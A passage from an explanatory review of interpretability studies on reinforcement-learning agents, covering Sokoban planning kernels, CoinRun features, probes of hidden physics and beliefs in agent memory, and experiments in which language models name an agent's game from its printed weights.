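| Two updates, with stop signals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The plan would otherwise extend onto the target and the square behind the box, so the network adds negative values there (−1 in this example). After two updates the two halves meet, and the plan contains the six pushes that move the box from column 2 to column 8. The top and bottom rows stay at zero because the kernel has no weight there.

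The position of the outer 1 encodes the game's rule that a push to the right increases the box's column by one. In the kernel for pushing down, the corresponding weight is above the centre.

The clear pattern is an average of many kernels. Most individual kernels differ from it, often by a shift or an extra square. The channels are also offset from the board by up to two squares. For example, two "push right" channels in the first layer are one row apart, so the kernel between them would look like a diagonal move to anyone who did not correct for the offset. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out the corrections by comparing each channel with the known positions of objects and the agent's future moves. They used the weights to show how the network applies the movement rule, but they needed the game to know which weights to average.

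### How plans stop, retreat and compete

Walls also produce negative values. When a plan runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative value back along the route, square by square, until the plan disappears and another can grow from an earlier fork. To test this, the researchers collected cases where a square's plan had collapsed next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

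The kernels that continue a plan in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so the network tries extending the plan straight ahead first. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, and only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes remained.

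Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the most valuable. The later results show that the network forms competing plans and has a way of choosing between them, but the choice depends mostly on which plan connects first.

This understanding was good enough to improve the network. Plans fade over long distances, so the original network failed on long zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying its recurrent kernels by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25, and another level up to 40 by 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix says 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

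### Which rules are in the weights

Once the channels are labelled, an analyst can read from the weights how far each move shifts a box, that walls block it, and where the agent must stand to push it. For example, one kernel copies the plan for a downward push into a channel for the agent's own steps, shifted up by one square because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down.

The penalty of 0.1 per step is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues loaded the network's memory with two half-built routes for the same box, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to fill in. The network selected the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it selected the shorter. So the path channels do not record a route's length, and the network usually selects short routes only because it finishes building them sooner. An analyst could infer that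 training favoured quick solutions, but not that each step carried a penalty of 0.1, because discounting later rewards would have a similar effect.

Other parts of the network's behaviour remain unexplained, such as when it switches from one box to another. Taufeeque and colleagues automatically labelled the channels in four more networks, trained from different seeds, by how well each channel predicted future moves, and found similar kernels. But all five networks were trained under the same rules. A test of reading rules would need to compare them with networks trained under different rules, for example with boxes that slide two squares per push. Nobody has shown how the kernels would change in that case.

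### Objects in a coin-collecting agent

In Sokoban, each kind of square has its own colour, but an agent that plays from more detailed pictures has to learn to recognise objects. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for this learned recognition in a network that plays CoinRun. In their version, the agent runs past enemies and circular saws to a coin that is always at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so the network's value estimate is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level.

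Their method has two steps. First, they divide the value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. If A is the list of activations and F(A) the value that the rest of the network computes from them, the share of activation k is

Aₖ · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂Aₖ)(αA) dα

This scales all the activations up from zero and tracks how much each one contributes to the value along the way. The contributions add up to F(A) − F(0). An activation with a positive contribution raises the estimated chance of success, and one with a negative contribution lowers it.

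The researchers then collected the shares from a few thousand pictures and, without using labels, compressed the layer's 32 channels into a handful of combinations, called features, that account for most of the shares. They named each feature by looking at the pictures that activated it most. One responded to coins, one to saws, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or enemies moving right.

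To check the feature names, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored a chosen feature, then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original | Saw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

The edits were well targeted but incomplete. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the unedited agent hit a saw in 32.2% of levels. Removing the feature increased the hit rate only about 39% as much as making the saws invisible did, so the network must have other ways to detect them.

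Much of Hilton and colleagues' method would work without their thorough knowledge of the game. An analyst who didn't know the game but had recorded pictures from it could compute the same features, see that one responding to round yellow things raises the value estimate, and guess that the agent is rewarded for coins. The guess would be right here, but whether a feature raises or lowers the estimate is not always a reliable clue to what is rewarded. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and Hilton and colleagues point out that a network could get the same estimate by adding 1% for each or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall.

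### Do varied levels make features readable?

Hilton and colleagues could interpret only one of the network's five convolutional layers well, the one that picks out objects. They noticed that CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, which led them to propose the diversity hypothesis: networks tend to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level.

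They tested it by training two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers, who weren't told the number, judged what share of each network's features made sense. These are averages calculated from their published results:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
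| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements were noisy, ranging from 3.75% to 52.5% at 100 levels. The judges could also sometimes guess how varied the training had been, because a network that has memorized its levels produces unusually smooth value estimates. They stopped judging once the trend looked clear to them. Hilton and colleagues called their hypothesis "highly unproven".

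The later studies provide only indirect evidence about the hypothesis. The Sokoban network was trained on 900,000 levels and has many readable channels, as the hypothesis predicts, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained on few levels. The Heist agent also played a game with generated levels, yet it used the same channels for all its keys, so varied levels may not be enough to give each object its own feature.

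If the hypothesis is right, an agent that experiences many strengths of gravity should develop a clearer feature for gravity than one that experiences only one. The CoinRun results are consistent with this, since the game's levels all follow the same few rules of motion and Hilton and colleagues could make little sense of the layers after the one that detects objects. But the Sokoban kernels show that a fixed rule can still be readable, at least when the network's layout matches the board.

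### The coin that seemed to be missing

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about coins in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They repeated Langosco and colleagues' moved-coin experiment to test whether the agent could avoid running past the coin by asking a better-trained agent for help when a situation looked unfamiliar.

An agent that asked for help when it was unsure of its next action mostly did so at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. An anomaly detector that read the agent's second-to-last layer triggered requests throughout the level, but not particularly when a coin appeared in the middle. Neither method clearly beat asking at random.

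To find out what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to call for help, this time on levels with misplaced coins. The network given the game's images called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when there wasn't one. The network given only the agent's second-to-last layer called for help 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% without, and tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

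The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the researchers did not train a probe to detect coins, even though they knew exactly what to look for. Asking near ledges worked very well, so the helper network may have gained little from using a faint coin signal. An earlier layer might also detect coins even if the second-to-last layer does not.

In Hilton and colleagues' network, by contrast, the coin affected the value estimate. The network computed that estimate and its actions from the same final hidden layer, so information about the coin must have reached that layer. When the network once misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, its value estimate jumped from 95% to 98%. The two teams used different versions of CoinRun and trained their agents separately, and either could explain why the results differed. Both agents were trained to reach a coin at the end of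 the level, so that goal alone did not determine whether a network would represent the coin.

### Settings that leave no trace

The million-point reward for an impossible jump left no trace because no agent ever received it. The coin is a harder case for a blind analyst, since it was the source of every reward that Trinh and colleagues' agent collected. The agent could earn those rewards by running right and avoiding hazards, so training did little to make the network distinguish a coin from the background. A setting can therefore determine every reward in training and still be absent from the trained network if the agent can do well without it.

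This makes a failed search hard to interpret. If an analyst finds no coin feature, the game may have had no coins, the agent may not have needed to notice them, or the feature may be there in a form that the method missed. Anyone who sets a blind test should therefore first check that the network represents the setting at all. For example, they could give an analyst the correct answers for some of the agents and see whether a probe can learn to predict the rest.

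## Decoding hidden physics and rules from an agent's memory

Sokoban's rules never change, but other games have a hidden rule that changes between episodes, such as whether left and right are swapped in the maze. An analyst has to look for the current rule in the agent's memory.

### Two rules and one informative move

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small case of this in the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The agent has to clear a board of nine objects by sorting each one into the right one of four buckets. If the game rejects a move, the object stays on the board. At the start of each episode, the game picks one of two rules and doesn't reveal which.

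| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules disagree about every shape, so one well-chosen move is enough to identify the rule. Suppose the agent's belief in each rule is 0.5 and it puts a triangle in bucket 2. Rule 2 accepts this move with probability 1 and rule 1 with probability 0. If the game accepts it, the belief in rule 2 becomes

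0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

and if the game rejects it, the belief becomes 0. Putting the triangle in bucket 0 would be a wasted move. Both rules reject it, so the belief would stay at 0.5. An ideal player makes half a mistake per board on average, always on the first move.

The trained agent often plays this way. In one episode under rule 1, it first put a triangle in bucket 2, as rule 2 requires. After the rejection, it put a triangle in bucket 3 and followed rule 1 from then on. Its weights were frozen, so the change must have come from its record of earlier moves. The agent is a transformer that rereads up to eight previous rounds at each decision, whereas a recurrent network carries a summary forward. The agent's "memory" of the rule consists of activations that it recomputes from that record at each decision.

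Feedback is often less reliable than this. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used a classic problem with two doors. Behind one is a treasure worth 10, and behind the other a tiger that costs the agent 100. For a cost of 1, the agent can listen for the tiger, but what it hears is sometimes wrong. This is how the belief that the tiger is on the left should change if the tiger stays put:

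| Reports so far | Reports 80% accurate | Reports 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Left, left | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Left, left, left | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Left, left, right | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the first column, each "left" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each "right" divides them by 4. Opening the right-hand door has a positive expected payoff once the belief exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. That takes two matching reports at 80% accuracy, or three at 70%. The agent needs to remember only how many more "left" than "right" reports it has heard, not their order.

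XLand-MiniGrid, a program that generates small grid worlds, has far more varied hidden rules. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each task as having a goal, such as holding a certain object, and rules that turn one tile into another when the agent interacts with it. The agent sees neither the goal nor the rules, but the simulator records both, so labeling data for a probe would take no extra work. No published study seems to have probed such an agent's memory for the rules. An agent in these worlds may also need memory for other reasons. In a task from *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), the goal is always a red ball, and memory can help because the ball is often outside the agent's 5 by 5 view.

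### Why memory helps when the physics varies

Suppose a cart is at distance x from its target, and a push of u moves it to x + bu. b is 1 in half of all episodes and −1 in the other half, like the swapped controls in the maze. A policy without memory might always push with u = −kx. If b is 1, the new distance is (1 − k)x, which shrinks only when k is between 0 and 2. If b is −1, it is (1 + k)x, which shrinks only when k is between −2 and 0. No value of k works in both cases, but an agent that remembers its last push can calculate b by comparing that push with the way the cart moved.

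*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers other collections of systems that no memoryless linear controller can stabilize, but that a controller using recent history can. When the physics varies less, a single memoryless policy can often work across all the systems, but it may be too cautious in some episodes and too forceful in others.

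This was the reasoning behind OpenAI's robot-hand experiments. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation, then ran it on a real hand. Since no simulation matched the real hand exactly, they randomized the simulated physics at the start of each episode and kept it fixed until the end.

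| Quantity | Range, relative to the standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Force gain of the motors | 75% to 150% |

They also randomized the joint limits and the strength and direction of gravity. They gave the policy a recurrent memory to store what the first few movements of an episode can reveal, for example how heavy the block is or how fast a finger moves. After five seconds, a probe on that memory correctly classified the block as larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, even though its size varied by only 5% either way.

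### What the robot hand remembered

In 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* extended these probes to more quantities. The researchers ran the policy in many simulated episodes and saved its memory after 1, 30, 60 and 120 steps of 0.08 seconds each. For each quantity, they trained a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units and tested it on new episodes with newly drawn values. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

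The probes read the cube's size well but its mass poorly. They read mass better from a second policy, which turned a plain block. The researchers suggest that this policy needed the mass because it tossed the block, whereas the first handled the cube more deliberately. Another possibility is that the cube policy stored a combination of quantities. If a block is 20% heavier and the force on it is also 20% greater, it accelerates just as before, so for some movements the policy needs only the ratio of force to mass.

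The researchers also divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins, each about 2 millimetres wide, and trained a probe to assign a probability to each. Assigning equal probability to every bin gives an uncertainty of 3 bits. The probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and levelled off at around 2 bits, equivalent to choosing between four equally likely bins. The researchers take this plateau as a sign that the policy stores only as much as it needs. The plateau could also be a limit of the probe, which they trained only on memories from 4.8 seconds into an episode.

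Across four block-turning policies, each trained on a wider range of physics than the last, the accuracy of decoding block size rose from 68% to 75%, 79% and 83%. This fits the diversity hypothesis that Hilton and colleagues proposed for CoinRun, but training time also increased across the first three policies, from less than a day to almost two weeks. If the researchers tested each policy on its own range of sizes, the wider ranges would also have made large and small blocks easier to tell apart.

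### A belief or a pile of memories

When a probe succeeds, it may be reading a compact belief from the agent's memory, or it may be picking the answer out of a long record of everything that has happened. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that can distinguish the two. The researchers trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The hidden values changed every 20 steps, and the researchers could calculate the ideal strategy exactly.

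For a machine that either pays or doesn't, the ideal belief depends only on how many times it has done each. If every payout probability is equally likely at first, a machine that has paid three times out of four should pay next time with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal strategy.

Mikulik and colleagues then trained one small network to translate the agent's memory into the ideal belief, and another to translate the belief back into the memory. The first is an ordinary probe. The second should do badly if the memory contains anything extra, such as the order of wins and losses, because one belief would then correspond to many different memories. They also checked whether the translated states led to the right outputs.

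The translations were accurate in almost all tasks. However, the translated states were often no closer to their targets for trained networks than for untrained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect". Even with random weights, a recurrent network mixes its inputs into its memory, and a flexible enough probe can extract the answer from the mixture. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the same test on an untrained network. OpenAI's probes were about as accurate as guessing at the first step, but this doesn't rule out the reservoir effect, because the memory had no history to mix yet.

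Kuo and colleagues applied the two-way test to a wider range of tasks and got less favourable results. Standard recurrent agents earned close to the maximum reward in most tasks, but the ideal belief predicted the contents of their recurrent memory poorly. Part of the difference may arise because Mikulik and colleagues first reduced each memory to its few main directions of variation, which discards much of what a belief would fail to predict.

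Kuo and colleagues also trained agents whose recurrent network learned to predict the next observation and reward, and passed the result to the policy through a narrow layer. The contents of that layer were much closer to the ideal belief. In one task, ten slot machines differ in value and an eleventh reveals which of them is best. The standard agent learned to try the eleventh machine first, but only the predictive agent consistently used what it revealed. The predictive agents would probably be easier for an analyst to read, but analysts can rarely choose how an agent is trained.

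The parts of the belief that an agent keeps depend on what it needs. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tracked this as recurrent networks learned action-values in T-shaped mazes and simulated mountain hikes. They estimated the mutual information between memory and belief, which is zero if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. It rose during training for variables that matter to good play and fell for those that don't. Random mixing wouldn't favour relevant variables, so it doesn't explain this difference. For a blind analyst, this means a hidden setting may fade from memory during training if the agent can do without it, much as the coin left no clear trace in Trinh and colleagues' agent.

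The layout of a building can also be a hidden setting. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) studied blind agents that sense only their own movement. Given the direction and distance of a goal, the agents reached it about 95% of the time in new environments, drawing on about 1,000 steps of experience. They followed walls and took shortcuts. Their memories contained maps of their surroundings, along with neurons that detect collisions, although nothing in the networks' design favoured mapping. The maps were selective and depended on the task.

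Such agents learn more than the layout of the current maze. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), transformer agents trained on many mazes found shortcuts in new ones and outperformed standard learning algorithms given the same experience. The paper attributes this to assumptions the agents had learned about this kind of maze. Those assumptions are in the weights, which a probe for the current maze's layout doesn't examine.

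### Testing whether the agent uses the information

OpenAI tested the robot hand's memory by disrupting it. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the policy had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. The timings include only trials that reached 50 flips, so the improvement can't come from difficult trials dropping out. After the 10th and 30th flips, the researchers either erased the memory or randomly chose new physics and left the memory alone. Either change slowed the next flip, but the policy then recovered.

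Changing the physics caused more failures than erasing the memory. The researchers think this is because the policy kept acting in ways that suited the old physics. The test effectively pairs the memory of one world with the physics of another, so it resembles resampling the entire memory. It is good evidence that the policy uses its memory, but it doesn't show that the policy uses the particular information a probe reads as "cube size", because all the physics changed at once. A more specific test would swap the memories of two episodes that differ only in cube size and check whether the hand moves as if it held the other cube.

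Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the part of an agent's memory that guides its route. They trained recurrent agents on 10 by 10 mazes, seen through a 3 by 3 window, and let them keep their memory when an episode restarted in the same maze. After a few episodes, an agent settled on a route and its memory cycled through a closed loop of states. They identified the combinations of memory values that best matched the shape of the route. When they supplied only those combinations and randomized the rest of the memory, the agent took the best route almost at once, and the most common time to settle on it fell from about 250 steps to about 50. Randomizing only those combinations removed the advantage.

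That makes them both sufficient and necessary for the shortcut in learning. They may still represent directions to follow rather than the positions of walls. One could test this by blocking the route and checking whether the agent immediately takes the best detour, which it could work out only if it had stored more than the route.

### What labels provide

Every probe for hidden physics here needed someone to choose the quantity and label the examples. A blind analyst given only the policy and some recordings would not know whether to look for mass, friction, damping or something else. (Richens and colleagues' questions recover transition probabilities without labelled examples, but they need an agent that accepts goals.)

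Without labels, an analyst can still look for activations that change early in an episode and then hold steady. A hidden rule's representation should behave this way because the rule is fixed within an episode and varies between episodes. In GOHR, such activations might fall into two groups after the first informative move. Gravity would be harder to spot this way because it varies continuously and would produce a gradual spread instead of separate groups.

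A steady signal may also represent something other than a rule. Andrychowicz and colleagues added an error to the hand's sensor readings and kept it constant within each episode, and the policy could learn to correct for it. If the policy stores the ratio of force to mass, the analyst will find a real physical quantity that is not on the experimenters' list of settings.

Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct their GOHR agent's activations and action scores, without giving it the rule or any other labels. They then compared its features with eight concepts they had defined themselves: the four shapes and four buckets the agent could choose. For each concept, they selected features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. On average, at least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and 100% of those involving a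 given bucket.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The features' errors add up, so when any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time. The concepts also describe the move the agent is about to make, so they are close to its output and don't directly reveal the rule.

Two individual features are more informative. One is active when the agent opens by putting a circle in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time, and the other when it puts a square in bucket 2, which consistently succeeds. With the table of rules, an analyst can match the first feature to testing rule 2 and the second to following rule 1. Without the table, an analyst could reconstruct both rules by listing which moves succeed together, but this requires only the record of accepted moves, not access to the network. Tan and colleagues used the autoencoder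 only to describe the activations and did not change any features to see whether the agent would switch rules.

Li and colleagues also found their loops without labels. The loops appeared in mazes and Procgen games, and their shapes differed between tasks. When the researchers slightly disturbed a trained agent, its memory returned to the loop, whereas in untrained networks small disturbances grew. An analyst could sort episodes by the shape of their loops. But to interpret the shapes, Li and colleagues had to choose a measure of how similar two routes are and compare it with the loops. The two correlated above 0.7 in each of ten dimensions. For a random network made to produce the same actions, the correlation fell sharply after the third dimension. An analyst with only the memory could see that two loops differed, but not that one represented a longer route.

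A person or program therefore has to name whatever a label-free method finds, and the name can depend on who or what chooses it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an automated analyst a model trained to follow a known decision rule based on a car's fuel economy, interior and horsepower. In five runs on the same model, the analyst described a structurally different rule almost every time and never found the complete one. The rules it described correctly predicted 47% to 87% of held-out decisions. Repeating the analysis and averaging the scores made the results less erratic but did not solve the problem.

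An analyst could check a proposed name for a group of an agent's memory states by using it to predict behaviour in new episodes. If the group means "heavy block", for example, making the block heavier should move the memory into that group, and setting the memory to a state in that group should make the agent grip as though the block were heavy. Both checks need a simulator, and the first needs one in which the analyst can change the block's mass.

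## Naming an agent's game from its weights alone

Most analysts so far had pictures from the game, recordings of the agent or a simulator. In November 2026, researchers tried to work without any of these. They printed the weights of small game-playing networks as text, added a short description of the inputs and outputs, and asked a large language model to name the game.

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT were the first to test whether a model could name an agent's game from its weights alone, in a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four networks trained with Proximal Policy Optimization on simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. The model had no tools and no list of candidate games, and it named all four games correctly with one attempt at each. *Same Fix, Different Weights*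 (Kundu, 2026) summarizes the experiment and repeats it with another model.

A model that always named the same famous game would have got at most one right, so the weights must have influenced the answers, but the prompt helped too. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that the prompt labelled the input channels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Astra therefore knew which inputs marked the things that earn reward, which is much of what a blind analyst is supposed to find out.

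The first layer also had separate weights for each square of the game's grid. In Breakout, the paddle moves only along the bottom of the screen, so the agent channel is always zero everywhere else and the weights there get no gradient during training. A plot of that channel's weights would probably show a stripe along the bottom.

Kundu says the post gives no grading rules or controls, though Takehi and colleagues call their results early and have released their logs. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra probably has this ability only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

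### Thirty readings of Atari networks

Kundu used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and trained new networks on the Atari 2600 games Breakout, Pong, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man. Each network had 13,586 weights, with 128 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 18 outputs. The inputs were the 128 bytes of the console's memory, each scaled to between 0 and 1. One byte might hold the ball's horizontal position and another the score. The outputs were the same 18 joystick and button combinations for every game, so one could tell from a network's shape only that it played Atari.

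The prompt stated that the network had learned an Atari game and that its inputs were memory bytes. It listed which output stood for which action but didn't give the meaning of any byte. Claude could answer that the weights were untrained. It couldn't run code.

Kundu wrote the grading rules before the first call to Claude. Claude made five attempts at each network, each in a fresh session. A game counted as identified if Claude named it in at least three of the five attempts and gave the same name in at most five of the fifteen attempts on the other networks. The second condition ruled out names that Claude gave often regardless of the network. As controls, Kundu added two untrained networks and copies of the trained networks with reordered hidden units.

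| Game | What stood out in the weights | Right | Right, units reordered | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Bytes that Claude remembered from Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.84 |
| Freeway | Positive biases on all "up" actions | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.65 |
| Breakout | Bytes that Claude remembered from Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Bytes that fitted no map Claude remembered | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0.17 |

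Claude was right in 14 of the 20 main attempts, and three of the four games passed. It recognised both untrained networks. A random guess among the four games would be right a quarter of the time, but Claude could have named any of the 60 or more games in the Atari collection.

Claude misidentified the Ms. Pac-Man network's game in all seven attempts, answering Breakout three times, Montezuma's Revenge twice, and Frostbite and Asterix once each. The network had learned something about the game, since it averaged 909 points against 272 for random play. Claude's stated confidence was a useful warning, since it averaged 0.71 for right answers and 0.23 for wrong ones, and never exceeded 0.30 for Ms. Pac-Man.

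These are small numbers. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 20 is 48% to 85%, and Kundu trained only one network per game. Kundu kept the grading rules in the project's own files instead of depositing them with an outside party, so readers have to trust that the rules were written before the answers. But Kundu has released every prompt and answer.

### From large rows to a game's name

Claude's explanations, of which Kundu could see summaries and final answers, show how it reached the names. Each line of the first-layer printout lists the 64 weights from one byte of memory. The length of the row for byte i is

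‖Wᵢ‖ = √(Wᵢ,₁² + Wᵢ,₂² + … + Wᵢ,₆₄²)

If byte i changes by some amount, the hidden units' inputs change by that amount times row i, so a byte with a long row has a strong effect on the network. In the Breakout network, bytes 99, 109, 70, 101, 105 and 103 had the longest rows. Kundu calculated the lengths separately and found that the longest rows were almost exactly the ones Claude had singled out, so this part of Claude's answer came from the weights.

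A reader also needs to know how Breakout uses the console's memory to get from byte 99 to the game's name. The AtariARI project has published maps of this memory use for Atari games. In its map for Breakout, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position and byte 101 its vertical position, and in its map for Pong, byte 51 holds the player's height. Claude's labels matched these maps, and in 18 of the 30 responses Claude explicitly relied on a remembered memory layout. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the long rows (bytes 1 to 3, 18, 42, 47, 116 and 118) but remembered no map that fitted them. These results support Barez's explanation, at least for Pong and Breakout, because Claude drew on already published work to name the games.

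In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up the screen across a busy road. The network's output layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each action's score. All six actions that include "up" had positive biases, from 0.076 to 0.126. The PPO networks started with biases of zero, so training produced these values. A bias of 0.126 raises the odds of an action by about 13% compared with one that has no bias, whatever is happening in the game. The effect is small, but its presence in all six upward actions suggests that the game rewards moving up.

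That is the closest Claude came to reading a goal from an agent's weights. Claude needed to know which outputs meant "up", and it named the game by relying on its prior knowledge that Freeway exists. An agent trained on a private game about climbing a ladder could have the same biases.

The length of a row can also be misleading. In MountainCar, a task from Kundu's next experiment, the weights on the car's velocity reached ±17, while those on the other inputs were at most 0.8. But velocity stays within ±0.07, and 17 × 0.07 = 1.19, so it had roughly as much effect as an input that ranges up to 1 and has weights of about 1.2. Claude twice inferred from the large weights that the input had a tiny range, and correctly named the task.

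### When the shape gives an answer

For the next experiment, Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar), and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Networks for these tasks would normally have different shapes, so a reader could identify the task by counting inputs and outputs. To prevent this, Kundu gave all four networks the same shape by adding inputs that were always zero and extra actions that repeated real ones.

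The first version had eight inputs and four actions, the same as LunarLander, which Kundu calls a design error. A second version had ten inputs and five actions so that it would not match any task in the group. The table combines five attempts on each network with two on its reordered copy.

| Task | Real inputs and actions | Right with 8 inputs, 4 actions | Right with 10 inputs, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
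| CartPole | 4 and 2 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Acrobot | 6 and 3 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| MountainCar | 2 and 3 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| LunarLander | 8 and 4 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

In the first version, Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of the 28 attempts. It was right in 7 of the 20 attempts on the main networks, and five of those correct answers were for LunarLander. These five are almost no evidence that Claude could recognize the game, because only 7 of its 26 "LunarLander" answers (27%) were for LunarLander networks, and a random pick from the four networks would give 25%. By contrast, all seven of its "Pong" answers in the Atari experiment were for the Pong network.

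Claude also explained away evidence against its answer. In the padded CartPole network, actions 0 and 2 push the cart one way and actions 1 and 3 push it the other, so the two actions in each pair had nearly equal scores. Claude noticed this in every CartPole attempt but mistook the pairs for the lander's two side engines. Its confidence in its wrong answers averaged about 0.82.

The second shape also matches a particular agent, one in a multi-agent game called simple_adversary. Claude named that game in 21 of 28 attempts, though with an average confidence of only 0.35. On the main networks, Claude was right in 6 of 20 attempts, fewer than the ten Kundu had required in advance as evidence that it was using more than the shape.

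Kundu then sorted the 28 answers by whether they mentioned padding or unused inputs. The 7 that did were all right, and the other 21 were all wrong. The right answers also used between 5,600 and 28,800 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning, compared with about 2,000 for the wrong ones. Noticing the padding seems to have been decisive, but Claude noticed it only for Acrobot and MountainCar. The CartPole network had six unused inputs, two more than Acrobot's, and Claude missed them in all seven attempts.

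### Rows that training never touched

In one attempt at the Acrobot network, Claude worked out how many inputs were real from the geometry of the first layer. The argument depends on how training changes a weight. In a basic update, the weight from input i to hidden unit j changes by

ΔWᵢ,ⱼ = η · xᵢ · eⱼ

where xᵢ is the value of the input, eⱼ measures how much the unit should rise or fall, and η is the step size. If xᵢ is always zero, so is the change. Proximal Policy Optimization usually rescales its updates, but a change of zero stays zero.

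The networks also started with orthogonal rows. Two rows are orthogonal if their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. Here is a layer with four inputs and four hidden units, in which inputs 3 and 4 are padding. We make one update with inputs of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and with η · e equal to 0.4, 0, −0.2 and 0 for the four units.

| Input | Row before the update | Row after the update | Length after |
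|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.7, −0.5, 0.4, −0.5 | 1.07 |
| 3 (padding) | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 (padding) | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 |

Before the update, every pair of rows has a dot product of zero. Afterwards, rows 3 and 4 still do:

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

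The other five pairs now have dot products between 0.15 and 0.30. An analyst who sees only the final weights can therefore tell that inputs 3 and 4 never carried a signal. Both of their rows also still have length 1.

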